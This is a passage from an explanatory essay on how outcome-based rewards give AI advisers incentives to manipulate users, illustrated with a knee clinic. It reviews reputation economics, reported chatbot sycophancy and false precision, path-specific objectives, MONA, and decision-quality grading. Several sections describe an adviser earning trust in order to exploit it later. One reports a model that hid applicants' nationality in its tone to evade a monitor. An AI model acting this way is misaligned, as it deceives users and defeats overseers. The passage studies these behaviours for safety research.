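An adviser can also gain from being consulted more often. If the clinic adds up the rewards from every consultation, and the patient has a 90% chance of coming back after each one, the adviser can expect nine more consultations. If the chance is 95%, it can expect nineteen. The ten extra consultations would add about 7 to its total reward, far more than any gain from compliance, and the adviser could get them by making her feel unable to decide alone. The clinic could remove this incentive by basing the reward on her health over a fixed period, however often she asks for advice.

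### Truth now, a lie later

The economics paper *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) examines trust between people who are unsure of each other's motives and can show they are reliable only through their actions. An adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and may eventually benefit from using that credibility to deceive the listener. Even an adviser whose interests oppose the listener's has a reason to tell the truth while little is at stake and save the lie for an important decision.

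How much a truthful record proves depends on what an unfriendly adviser would have said. Suppose a patient thinks an adviser is equally likely to be friendly or unfriendly, and that a friendly one always tells the truth. If an unfriendly one tells the truth with probability *q*, then after *n* verified truths her belief that the adviser is friendly should be

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*qⁿ*).

If unfriendly advisers tell the truth early on with probability *q* = 0.5, two true answers raise her belief that the adviser is friendly from 0.50 to 0.80. If they always tell the truth early on (*q* = 1), her belief stays at 0.50 however many answers she checks.

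In *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016), a sender knew whether the right answer was 0 or 1 and sent a receiver a message about it. The receiver chose a number between 0 and 1, earned more the closer it was to the right answer, and then learned whether the message had been true. Each pair played twenty rounds, and the fifth round counted five times as much as any other. One sender in five was a machine that always told the truth. The others were people who earned more when the receiver was further off. They had to lie about half the time but could choose when, and the receivers knew this lie rate.

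About 27% of senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth. Receivers trusted them too much, and these senders earned more than the other human senders. Standard game theory can't explain this result, because senders using this tactic outnumbered truthful machines, and a receiver who understood that would have been wary of a perfect record.

Ettinger and Jehiel explain this by proposing that about three-quarters of people reason coarsely. A coarse receiver assumes that human senders lie half the time in every round. After four true messages, the receiver's belief that the sender is a machine rises from 20% to 80%, and the receiver thinks the fifth message is 90% likely to be true. Against such a receiver, a sender who tells four truths and then lies earns 4.41 over the first five rounds, while one who lies at once and loses the receiver's trust from then on earns 2.36.

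The tactic was about as common when the fifth round counted ten times as much, or when only one sender in ten was a machine. But its share fell to 5% when the game ended right after the fifth round, and the coarse-reasoning account doesn't explain that drop.

The human senders in this experiment wanted the receivers to fail, whereas an adviser rewarded for recoveries mostly shares its patients' interests and conflicts with them only over particular decisions. Suppose the patient who would rather live with a stiff knee has checked the adviser's answers about painkillers and bandages, and all were correct. She will probably trust it about surgery too. But the adviser had no reason to mislead her about bandages, so its accuracy there is weak evidence that it will respect her wish to avoid an operation. The adviser can exploit her trust without planning to. If its reward covers the whole series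 of consultations, training favors giving accurate answers when they build trust, then using that trust to persuade her when doing so increases the reward.

In Sobel's setting, as in the experiment, a single lie reveals that an adviser is unfriendly. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to advisers whose information is unreliable, such as insiders and gurus who comment on asset prices. A dishonest adviser in this model can manipulate people repeatedly without ever being fully found out, because honest advisers are sometimes wrong too.

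Medicine has the same problem. At the knee clinic, patients recover 75% of the time with the suitable treatment and 45% of the time with the wrong one. Suppose a patient thinks the adviser is equally likely to be honest or to be sending her to the wrong treatment. One failed treatment should lower her belief in its honesty from 50% to 31%. Two recoveries afterward should raise it to 56%, so an adviser that misled her once can repair its reputation with a little good advice.

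### A well-meaning adviser that shades the truth

Even an adviser that wants exactly what the patient wants may have a reason to mislead her. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, imagines a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker she advises may decide that she is racist and discount her later advice. Because she cares only about good policy, she may recommend affirmative action to keep her influence over future decisions.

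In Morris's model, an adviser gets an imperfect signal about which of two options is right. A good adviser shares the decision maker's aims, while a bad one always pushes the same option. The decision maker sees how things turn out, revises his opinion of the adviser and consults her again. Applied to the clinic, suppose surgery and physiotherapy are equally likely to be right, and the adviser reads the scan correctly 80% of the time. The patient thinks there is a 50% chance that it is biased and recommends surgery to everyone. If she expects an unbiased adviser to report what it sees, her belief that it is unbiased should change like this:

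| Recommendation | Treatment that proves right | Belief that the adviser is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapy | Either | 100% |
| Surgery | Surgery | 44% |
| Surgery | Physiotherapy | 17% |

An adviser who recommends surgery loses some of the patient's trust, even when surgery was right. Morris measures the loss from a decision as the squared distance between the truth and the decision maker's action. Here the action is how strongly the patient leans toward surgery, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the scan points to surgery and an unbiased adviser recommends physiotherapy anyway, the expected loss on this decision rises by 0.32, while the extra trust reduces the expected loss on a later decision of the same kind by about 0.026. The adviser therefore does better by misleading her now if the later decision matters more than about twelve times as much.

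Patients who know this will also discount a recommendation of physiotherapy. Morris proves that when a good adviser cares enough about its reputation, its advice conveys nothing in equilibrium. The adviser in the model has no conflict of interest, and it cares about its reputation only because it wants people to heed its good advice later. So if an AI's reward covers many consultations, matching that reward perfectly to a patient's interests would not guarantee honest advice in any single one.

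In Morris's account, reputation also restrains biased advisers and helps people learn which advisers are biased, and either benefit can outweigh the loss of honest advice. A decision maker who could commit to ignoring past advice would remove the good adviser's reason to shade the truth. The clinic could approximate this by withholding the adviser's past recommendations from both the adviser and the patient at each new consultation, but patients would then lose a way to recognize a bad adviser.

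### How chatbots win trust

In these models, advisers build trust through what they report about the facts. A chatbot can also gain trust through flattery, intimacy and false confidence, or by discouraging people from asking anyone else. One way to tell the difference is to ask what would happen if the advice got worse, since trust based on accuracy would fall once people noticed, but trust based on flattery might not.

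The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is the clearest case of training that made a deployed chatbot more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The case is evidence about a trained incentive, but the update rewarded approval rather than the results of advice, and OpenAI had changed several things at once. The case also does not show that users became dependent on the chatbot.

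The largest source of evidence about users is Anthropic's study of Claude, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale, from none to severe, for three risks: that the conversation could give the user false beliefs, that the user was handing over moral judgments, and that the user was handing over decisions or actions that depend on personal values. The researchers call these risks "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user really values or does next.

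Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At least a moderate risk of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

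Claude encouraged false beliefs in ways already seen in the knee clinic. The most common was sycophantic validation, such as telling users who feared surveillance that they were right. Users usually asked for this validation and then built on it. The next most common was false precision, or giving exact answers about things nobody could know. Claude made things up outright less often.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of reliance. One group of users consulted Claude before almost every action, with questions such as "should I shower or eat first", and worried about reaching their message limits. Some dismissed therapy or family as unhelpful, and some avoided other support even when Claude recommended it. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other support had collapsed. People in that position may rely on a chatbot because they have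 nobody else, so these figures can't show that Claude made anyone dependent.

Conversations in which users treated Claude as an authority were more likely to show both disempowerment potential and signs that this potential had been realized. In 0.018% of all conversations, users had acted in ways that seemed to conflict with their values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". The true rate is probably higher, since people who regret taking advice may never go back to tell the chatbot.

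The study's data on users' ratings are more relevant to incentives. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average where users had acted against their values or accepted judgments that weren't their own, and those cases often included expressions of regret. A developer who trained on the ratings would therefore penalize some of the harm that users notice and reward much of the harm they don't. But each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

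Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each and checked which ones the model favored. Selecting answers by its scores did not much change the share that were disempowering. This is the study's most direct evidence about a training incentive, and it suggests a weaker pull toward disempowering answers than the users' ratings do. The test covered only single replies to artificial prompts, so it can't show what a reward covering many consultations would favor.

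### When deference makes sense

Following advice without checking it can still be reasonable. Deference means following advice because of who gave it, without weighing the reasons, and people sensibly defer to doctors and pilots every day. Sharma and colleagues count deference as disempowering only when it leads to false beliefs, or to judgments or actions that conflict with the person's own values.

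The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of when an authority is legitimate. Roughly, a person should accept someone's directives if following them would help her act on the reasons that already apply to her better than trying to work out what those reasons require. The directives should also replace her own weighing of those reasons rather than being added to it. Linda Zagzebski applies a similar idea to belief. A person can be justified in taking a belief from someone else if she judges conscientiously that she is more likely to reach the truth that way than by working it out herself.

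The clinic's patients fit this account well, since without advice they can only guess. When a type A patient follows her own guess instead of honest advice, her chance of success drops from 80% to 65%. If she treats the recommendation as one consideration among many, she loses part of its benefit.

Critics have objected that replacing one's own judgment entirely with an adviser's goes too far. A patient who has stopped weighing reasons altogether couldn't reject an absurd recommendation, such as surgery on her healthy knee. It seems better for her to keep enough judgment to recognize a gross error, even if she can't improve on the adviser's ordinary recommendations.

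Raz's condition also requires more than an adviser who knows more than the patient, because the reasons that apply to her include what she cares about. An adviser with a perfect record of predicting recoveries may still be a poor authority for a patient who would rather live with a stiff knee, because its recommendations leave out her main reason. She could sensibly defer to it about the odds, but not about what to do given those odds. Raz also allowed that in some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well, and whether to have an operation may be one of them.

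Her grounds for trusting the adviser matter too. Independent checks on hard cases are better grounds than warmth, because a bad adviser would probably have failed the checks but could be just as warm as a good one. Zagzebski's requirement of a conscientious judgment is hard to meet here, because the adviser has influenced the judgment that is supposed to justify trusting it.

### Keeping trust tied to accuracy

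A developer could try to exclude trust from the adviser's objective, or leave the objective alone and make it harder for the adviser to win trust by anything other than good advice.

An adviser can keep its confidence calibrated by expressing only as much as its record supports. Listeners usually find a confident source more believable, which is why false promises work. But research on witnesses by Tenney and colleagues, summarized in the Association for Psychological Science's *Truth and Lies, Courts and Spies*, found that this preference can reverse when people have the information to judge whether a source is calibrated. They then found a source that was unsure about the right things more believable than one that was always sure.

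Long relationships help because they let a patient see whether the adviser's promises come true. About three in four of the clinic's promises come true for patients who follow its advice, so the chance that five in a row come true is about 24%. An adviser that promises certainty every time will probably disappoint a regular patient soon. This protection fails if the adviser can persuade her that her knee turned out well when it didn't.

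An adviser can give its sources, the success rates and the facts that would change its recommendation, so that a patient or her doctor can verify them. Their choice of what to check matters as much as how often they check. Verifying answers about bandages is weak evidence that an adviser is friendly if an unfriendly one would also have given them. If a friendly adviser always tells the truth about surgery and an unfriendly one does so only one time in ten, a single verified answer should raise the patient's belief that the adviser is friendly from 50% to 91%. Checking should therefore concentrate on decisions where the adviser has most to gain from lying, though these are often the hardest to check.

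**Second opinions.** When two advisers who are each right 80% of the time agree on one of two treatments, the chance that they are right is 94% if their mistakes are independent, but still only 80% if they always make the same mistakes. Two chatbots with similar training data and rewards could share more of their mistakes than it appears, so asking a human specialist may help more than asking a third chatbot.

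An adviser that gains when a patient follows its advice also has a reason to discourage the patient from seeking a second opinion. For serious decisions, the clinic could arrange the second opinion itself, without telling the second adviser what the first one recommended.

**Advice that builds skill.** Suppose the adviser teaches a patient to recognize which type of problem she has, and she gets it right 80% of the time. Choosing alone, she would then succeed 69% of the time instead of 60%. With honest advice that she follows 70% of the time, her success rate rises from 0.705 to 0.732. Whether the adviser gains from teaching her depends on how the clinic computes its reward:

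| Reward | Without teaching | With teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate across all her decisions | 0.705 | 0.732 |
| Improvement over what she would now achieve alone | 0.105 | 0.042 |
| Total successes in consultations, if teaching halves them from twenty to ten | 14.1 | 7.3 |

The first reward favors teaching. The second seems fairer because it credits the adviser only for what it adds, but it penalizes the adviser for making her more capable. A clinic could avoid this by comparing her results with those from before she first used the adviser. It could also sometimes test how well she decides without help, following the example of Macina and colleagues' tutors.

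Not every patient wants to learn. Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill needn't disempower anyone, as when people with satellite navigation forget how to steer by the stars. Someone who will have only one knee operation has little reason to learn about knees, and may be better off with a trustworthy adviser and a second opinion. Skill is more useful to someone with a chronic illness, who makes similar decisions every week and will sometimes have to make them when the adviser is unavailable or wrong.

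## Training an adviser to ignore some of its effects on the user

Sources, second opinions and lessons in decision-making make it harder for an adviser to win trust with little effort, but its reward still rises when it succeeds. A developer could instead calculate the reward as if some of the adviser's effects on the patient had never happened. The adviser could still change her trust, but doing so would not increase its reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops a general version of this idea.

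### Delicate states

A delicate state is a part of the world that is subtle, meaning it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are an example, since a developer may be unable to rank them or may think it wrong to try. Sometimes the obstacle to writing a reward is legal. A developer could easily reward a trading program for moving a share price, but that might be market manipulation.

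Farquhar and colleagues remove the incentive to control a subtle state, whereas developers usually look for a better reward. Removing the incentive keeps people safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right spots but survives fumbling or even being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think for themselves and are exposed to many competing influences. This argument is weaker for a patient who discusses her knee with one chatbot every evening, since she may hear few competing views about it.

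### The calculation

The method has four steps:

1. Choose the protected variable *Z*, such as how readily patients follow the adviser.
2. Choose a default action *ā*, and estimate *Z_ā*, the value *Z* would have had if the adviser had taken that action.
3. For each action *a* open to the adviser, calculate the reward using *Z_ā* in place of the value that *a* would really produce.
4. Train the adviser to maximize the result.

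Apart from a constant, the path-specific objective for an action is

*U*(*π*, *a*, *Z_ā*),

where *U* is the total reward and *π* is the policy the adviser expects to follow afterward. Whatever *a* changes without going through *Z* still counts. In the causal diagram, the calculation deletes the arrows that lead from the adviser's action to *Z*, so the adviser has no control incentive over *Z*.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the default:

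- A policy baseline simulates how *Z* would develop under a policy the developer trusts, such as sending every patient a standard leaflet. This is the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- A state baseline uses a rule for how *Z* normally changes, for instance that trust grows slightly with each visit.
- A fixed state leaves *Z* at a recorded value, such as its value when the adviser acts. This works if the developer expects little change.

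Whichever the developer uses, the estimate must not depend on the action it helps to score, or the incentive returns.

The objective doesn't require the adviser to keep *Z* constant. Unlike a penalty on changed preferences, it gives a recommender no reason to keep its user from developing new interests.

### Two toy experiments

In the first experiment, an agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. Farquhar and colleagues then protected the person's position by fixing it at "on the path" whenever they calculated the reward. The short way then appears blocked even after a push, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1.

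The new agent still responds to events. When the researchers made one action in ten random, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short way, which the person no longer blocked. Its average reward was 1.43.

The other experiment simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked on an article came back more often, and users grew more interested in whatever topics the system showed them. The researchers protected users' preferences but not their loyalty, reasoning that a recommender may fairly earn loyalty through good service. Every ten steps, training replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best, ranking them by the new objective instead of the ordinary score.

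All three defaults slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. But even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users come to like what they see. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, so it causes drift even without an incentive to do so.

These are early results from toy settings. The researchers wrote the rules for how preferences changed and could read every simulated user's preferences exactly, but developers can do neither with patients.

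### Tests on language models

The closest test on language models concerns *MONA*, the short-sighted training method that Farquhar also helped develop. It adds an overseer's approval to each step's immediate reward, based on how useful the overseer thinks the step will be later.

In one experiment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject the loan from the rewritten version alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewrite, describing the same finances more favorably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality missed this. Models trained with MONA didn't learn to do it.

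The trick came back when the researchers scored each summary by the result a frozen copy of the model achieved with it, instead of by the overseer's judgment. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces another of the experiments, says that the method may turn back into ordinary reinforcement learning as approval depends more on outcomes. An adviser scored on patients' recoveries is already close to that point.

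This is good evidence that removing part of a language model's objective can remove a strategy that depended on it. Neither language-model experiment involved a user the model could persuade, so they aren't evidence about protecting a user's beliefs. *MONA* also states that the method can't fix faults within a single answer, such as flattery.

### Holding the follow rate constant

If the knee clinic protects everything that advice changes in a patient's mind, every message gets a reward of 0.60, the same as patients achieve without advice, so a correct diagnosis is no longer rewarded more than a wrong one.

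The clinic could instead protect only the follow rate, and hold it at the 0.70 that honest advice produces:

| What the adviser does | Ordinary reward | All beliefs protected | Follow rate held at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the wrong treatment, with caveats | 0.495 | 0.60 | 0.495 |
| Recommends the right treatment, with caveats | 0.705 | 0.60 | 0.705 |
| Recommends the right treatment and promises certainty | 0.7425 | 0.60 | 0.705 |
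| Recommends the right treatment and explains it so well that 90% follow | 0.735 | 0.60 | 0.705 |
| Recommends the right treatment, with caveats, and talks patients into calling a bad knee good | 0.805 | 0.60 | 0.805 |

Holding the follow rate constant removes the 0.0375 in reward that the adviser gained from false certainty and keeps the 0.105 it gains from matching patients to treatments. False promises and honest advice then receive the same reward, so a small penalty for false statements is enough to favor honesty. Under the ordinary reward, the penalty would have to exceed 0.0375 per false promise, or 0.375 per false promise caught if the clinic caught only one in ten.

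The adviser also loses its reward for explaining things well. And it still gains from changing patients' reports unless the clinic protects those too.

The patient who would rather live with a stiff knee needs more protection than this. If the calculation assumes a 70% chance that she follows any recommendation, the adviser earns 0.71 for recommending surgery and 0.50 for recommending physiotherapy. If the clinic protects her wants instead, and she knows the odds, the calculation assumes she chooses physiotherapy whatever the adviser tells her. The adviser then earns 0.50 for every message and gains nothing by pressing her.

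A flat rate of 0.70 is also too crude for real advice. A patient who learns that her chances are 80% with surgery and 50% with physiotherapy should be more likely to follow the recommendation than one whose chances are 55% and 50%. The clinic would want to count the effect of those facts and hold constant any effect of how the adviser presents them. To do that, it needs a causal model that separates what patients learn about their options from how hard the adviser pushes.

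### Separating facts from pressure

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael study a version of this problem in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024). They define the isolated effect of a textual feature, such as humor, as the average difference it makes to readers when the rest of the text varies in the same way with and without it. This is difficult to estimate because features of language tend to occur together. A text with factual errors may also be inflammatory, so someone who simply compared texts with and without errors would attribute the effect of both features to the errors.

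Describing the rest of the text in more detail captures more of what affects readers, but a very detailed description can almost determine whether the feature is present, which leaves few comparable texts without it. Lin and colleagues can measure how much information could be missing before an estimate's sign might be wrong. Their method recovered the right effects in tests where they knew the answers.

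A developer can generate combinations of content and tone that are missing from existing texts, which gives it an advantage over researchers who study only those texts. For example, it could have a model present the same odds in a flat tone and a warm one, and show each version to randomly chosen patients. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) offers a way to keep the meaning of a model's output consistent across situations without requiring identical words, though someone still has to decide which features count as meaning.

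Even then, some features can't be fully separated. *Text-Transport* (2023) notes that optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion, so its separate effect can be hard to interpret. The clinic's false promise is a harder case because "surgery will fix your knee" conveys the recommendation and the false certainty in the same words, so removing the certainty changes the factual claim as well as the tone. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) argues that an estimate also has to consider how a reader perceives a property of the text, and some patients will hear "four in five" as a promise.

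The pressure that warmth or repetition adds to a message can probably be roughly separated from the information in it. This is much harder for the choice and order of facts, and a clinic would do better to check factual claims against its records than to estimate how much pressure they add.

### What the data can't settle

Even with a clean separation, the clinic must calculate what would happen in a situation nobody observes, where a patient hears one message but trusts the adviser as if she had heard another. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, call such quantities "cross-world" because one person can't receive both treatments at once. Calculating them from ordinary data requires assumptions that no experiment on the original treatment can fully check.

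Robins and colleagues prefer to split the treatment into components that someone could deliver separately. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) gives the example of a cigarette, split into nicotine and everything else. If each acts on the body in its own way, a trial of nicotine-free cigarettes can answer a question that would otherwise depend on a hypothetical smoker.

The clinic could try the same thing. The adviser would choose the treatment and the facts, and a fixed template would present them to a random group of patients. If the clinic rewarded the adviser only for that group's results, its tone with everyone else would not affect its reward. The clinic could then observe how patients respond to a neutral delivery instead of having to imagine it. But it would still have to check the facts, and the adviser would get no training in how to explain them.

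Excluding an effect on the user is harder when consultations are repeated. Suppose a patient recovers after the adviser's first recommendation. Her better health should count, but her recovery also raises her trust at the next consultation, and the clinic wants to exclude that effect. The calculation therefore has to treat her as recovered when measuring her health and as not recovered when predicting her trust. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, experiments generally can't identify path-specific effects beyond a single step. Developers have to rely on further assumptions, which they can build into a simulation.

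*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes how this training can fail when two effects on the user always occur together in the data. In its example, a mobile game matches new players against experts who carry an expensive mace. The new players lose, overrate the mace and buy one. To remove the incentive to change players' opinions of the weapons, the developer predicts purchases as if those opinions had stayed the same. But losing to a mace also teaches players how to use one, so every player in the data who learns this skill also overrates the mace. A model that attributes the purchases to the skill fits the data perfectly and keeps recommending the same matches.

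A clinic would face the same ambiguity if its adviser's bold messages were also its most detailed. It couldn't tell from its records whether patients followed those messages because they understood more or because they felt more certain. If the model attributed this to understanding, bold messages would still score 0.7425.

Simulated users could supply some of the missing comparisons. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a language model with a frozen simulator that predicts how the same user would respond to different recommendations. They built it to increase engagement, but a developer could use similar comparisons to estimate a default. Instructing a simulated patient to remain unconvinced would not be enough, though. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) warns that giving a simulator a target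 outcome doesn't produce a causally sound interaction. Shen and colleagues also found that current models' predictions of how conversations change beliefs are systematically miscalibrated.

### Influence without an incentive

A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post illustrates what the method can achieve. A recommender plans a series of five posts, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. Each post about cats has a 50% chance of a click. The first post about pandas has a 40% chance, but anyone who clicks on it becomes so fond of pandas that they click on all the rest. An ordinary system predicts an average of 2 clicks from pandas and about 0.97 from cats, so it shows pandas. A system that calculates as if the user's opinions stayed constant predicts only 0.66 from pandas, so it shows cats.

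But the comment also points out that if every available post changes opinions, the user's opinions will change whichever the system picks. Similarly, the clinic's adviser may have to describe life after surgery to answer a patient's question, and the description may change what she wants even though the adviser gains nothing from the change.

The model could also keep making false promises out of habit. With the follow rate held constant, false promises get the same reward as honest advice, so training would not discourage a confident tone the model picked up from human writing. Choosing between trained versions by their patients' recoveries would restore the old incentive, so the clinic would have to use the protected reward for that choice too.

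Whether this leftover influence is harmful depends on how stable the affected state is, and Farquhar and colleagues say that proving a state stable is an open problem. Trust in a chatbot doesn't seem stable, since fluent answers can raise it even when the chatbot has no incentive to raise it.

### Choosing what to protect

Every variable the clinic might protect also carries some influence that patients would welcome:

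| What the clinic protects | What the adviser no longer gains from | Useful influence that also stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| The follow rate | False promises | Clearer explanations |
| Wants | Talking a patient into surgery | Helping a patient overcome a fear she wants to lose |
| Trust in later consultations | Flattery | Earning trust through accuracy |
| Beliefs about how the knee turned out | Talking patients into calling a bad knee good | Helping patients recognize normal healing |

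It can be hard to tell in advance which effects an adviser should be trained to ignore. A developer worried about compulsive use might train a tutoring program to ignore its effect on students' engagement. But Chung and colleagues attributed the whole improvement in exam scores in their Python course to engagement, measured by how long students worked and how many attempts they made. This kind of analysis can't fully rule out other causes, but if it is right, ignoring engagement would have removed the tutor's reward for what improved the scores.

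Protecting a patient's belief from the adviser's influence can also leave a mistake uncorrected. Suppose an advertisement has convinced her that surgery never fails. If the clinic fixes that belief at its starting value, the adviser's reward depends on her overconfidence, much as the agent in the ice-cream task takes the short way once the person is already in the river. The adviser did not create the belief, but it gains nothing by correcting it. A doctor would have a duty to tell her the real odds, and the clinic would need a separate rule to make the adviser do the same.

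## Rewarding the quality of the decision instead of its result

Enforcing a rule that the adviser must tell patients the real odds requires judging the advice itself, whatever happens to the knee afterward. A developer could base the whole reward on such judgments. A grader (a person or another model) would assess how good the advice was, given what the adviser could have known, without waiting to see who recovers, much as one doctor reviews another's notes.

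### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Decision analysts, who study how people should choose under uncertainty, judge the quality of a decision separately from its outcome. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes Ward Edwards, who called a decision a bet and said that judging it must depend on "the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". At the knee clinic, surgery is the right recommendation for type A patients even though it fails 20% of the time, and the wrong one for type B patients even though it succeeds 40% of the time.

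Most people accept this distinction but still judge decisions by their results. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. Across all the matched pairs, a good outcome raised ratings by 0.70. Seven of the eight students who were asked whether outcomes should count said no, but they too gave higher ratings when the outcome was good.

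Baron and Hershey repeated the test with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody can know more than the odds, because the students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. A better result still raised ratings by 9.9 points on a scale from −30 to 30. Ratings also rose by 5.0 points when the option the gambler turned down would have paid less.

In their last experiment, 111 students said how willing they were to let a classmate choose between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card won each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. Some students read that the classmate tried the unknown deck, lost, switched to the known one and lost again. Others read that the classmate won, switched and won again. Switching makes sense after a loss, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck has few red ones, but makes little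 sense after a win. Yet among the students who read about the two wins, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose and 1 became less willing. Among those who read about the two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

The original samples were small, but the effect held in a larger study. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) showed each of 692 people one version of the heart case. The outcome shifted ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and by 0.64 among people who said the outcome shouldn't matter.

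Language models that learn from their own records can make a similar mistake. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) used 256 invented worlds in which an agent chooses between two tools of known reliability. The researchers scripted a first run, assigned its result, and had a model write a lesson for the next run. When the better tool had failed by chance, models that read both the lesson and the report of the failure were more likely to choose the worse tool. Adding three sentences about decision quality to the instructions for writing lessons lowered the rate at which models chose the worse tool after a chance failure to 7.5%.

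### How many patients it takes

The ex ante score of a recommendation is its expected value for the user, given what the adviser could have known when it gave the advice:

*Q*(*a*) = sum over outcomes *o* of P(*o* | *a*, *k*) × *u*(*o*).

Here *a* is the recommended option, *k* is the knowable information, and *u*(*o*) is how much the user values outcome *o*. If a recovery counts as 1 and a failure as 0, surgery scores 0.80 for every type A patient, including the one in five whose operation fails.

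Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, apply the same standard to people in experiments. Taking an umbrella when rain is forecast isn't a mistake just because the day stays dry. They add that researchers can fault a decision only if the participant had enough information to work out the best one. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that found fault with people's choices, only 10 gave participants enough information.

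For an adviser, the difficult part is *k*. Suppose it never looks at the scan. As far as it knows, surgery and physiotherapy each work 60% of the time, so any recommendation is as good as any other, and a grader who considers only what the adviser knew must give it full marks. A grader who considers what it could have found out will deduct 0.15 on average, the difference between 0.60 and the 0.75 that the right treatments achieve. Patients need the second standard, because under the first an adviser loses no marks for ignoring the scan.

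An outcome reward gets each patient's luck wrong, but over many patients the luck averages out. The number of patients this takes can be large. Suppose the clinic wants to tell an adviser whose patients recover 75% of the time from one whose patients recover 60% of the time. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there. The number of patients it needs for each adviser is

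*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.40) / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 149.

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary through luck, and the denominator is the squared difference between the advisers' success rates. So the clinic needs about 150 patients for each adviser. If only 70% of patients follow the better adviser, its success rate falls to 0.705 and the clinic needs about 320 per adviser.

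A grader who can read the scans and knows the odds needs about five cases to tell a good adviser from one that guesses. An adviser that guesses between two treatments would name the right one five times in a row only 3% of the time. Grading the decision helps most when decisions are rare or take years to play out, because there might never be enough cases to reward advice by its outcomes.

### Scoring the advice or the decision

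The clinic can apply the ex ante score to the treatment the adviser recommends or to the treatment the patient goes on to choose.

| What the adviser does | Success that patients report | Score of the advice as given | Score of the decision as taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the wrong treatment, with caveats | 0.495 | 0.45 | 0.495 |
| Recommends the right treatment, with caveats | 0.705 | 0.75 | 0.705 |
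| Recommends the right treatment and explains it so well that 90% follow | 0.735 | 0.75 | 0.735 |
| Recommends the right treatment and promises certainty | 0.7425 | 0.75 | 0.7425 |
| Recommends the right treatment, with caveats, and talks patients into calling a bad knee good | 0.805 | 0.75 | 0.705 |

Neither score uses what patients say about their knees, so the adviser gains nothing by changing their reports. Scoring the advice as given also removes the reward for compliance, because the score is the same whether or not the patient follows the recommendation. But it removes the reward for being understood too, since the right recommendation would earn 0.75 even in a language the patient couldn't read. Scoring the decision as taken restores the reward for clear explanations, but also the reward for false promises.

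Either score can protect the patient who would rather live with a stiff knee, as long as the clinic records her standards before the adviser speaks to her. If the adviser then talks her into surgery, her decision gets a lower score.

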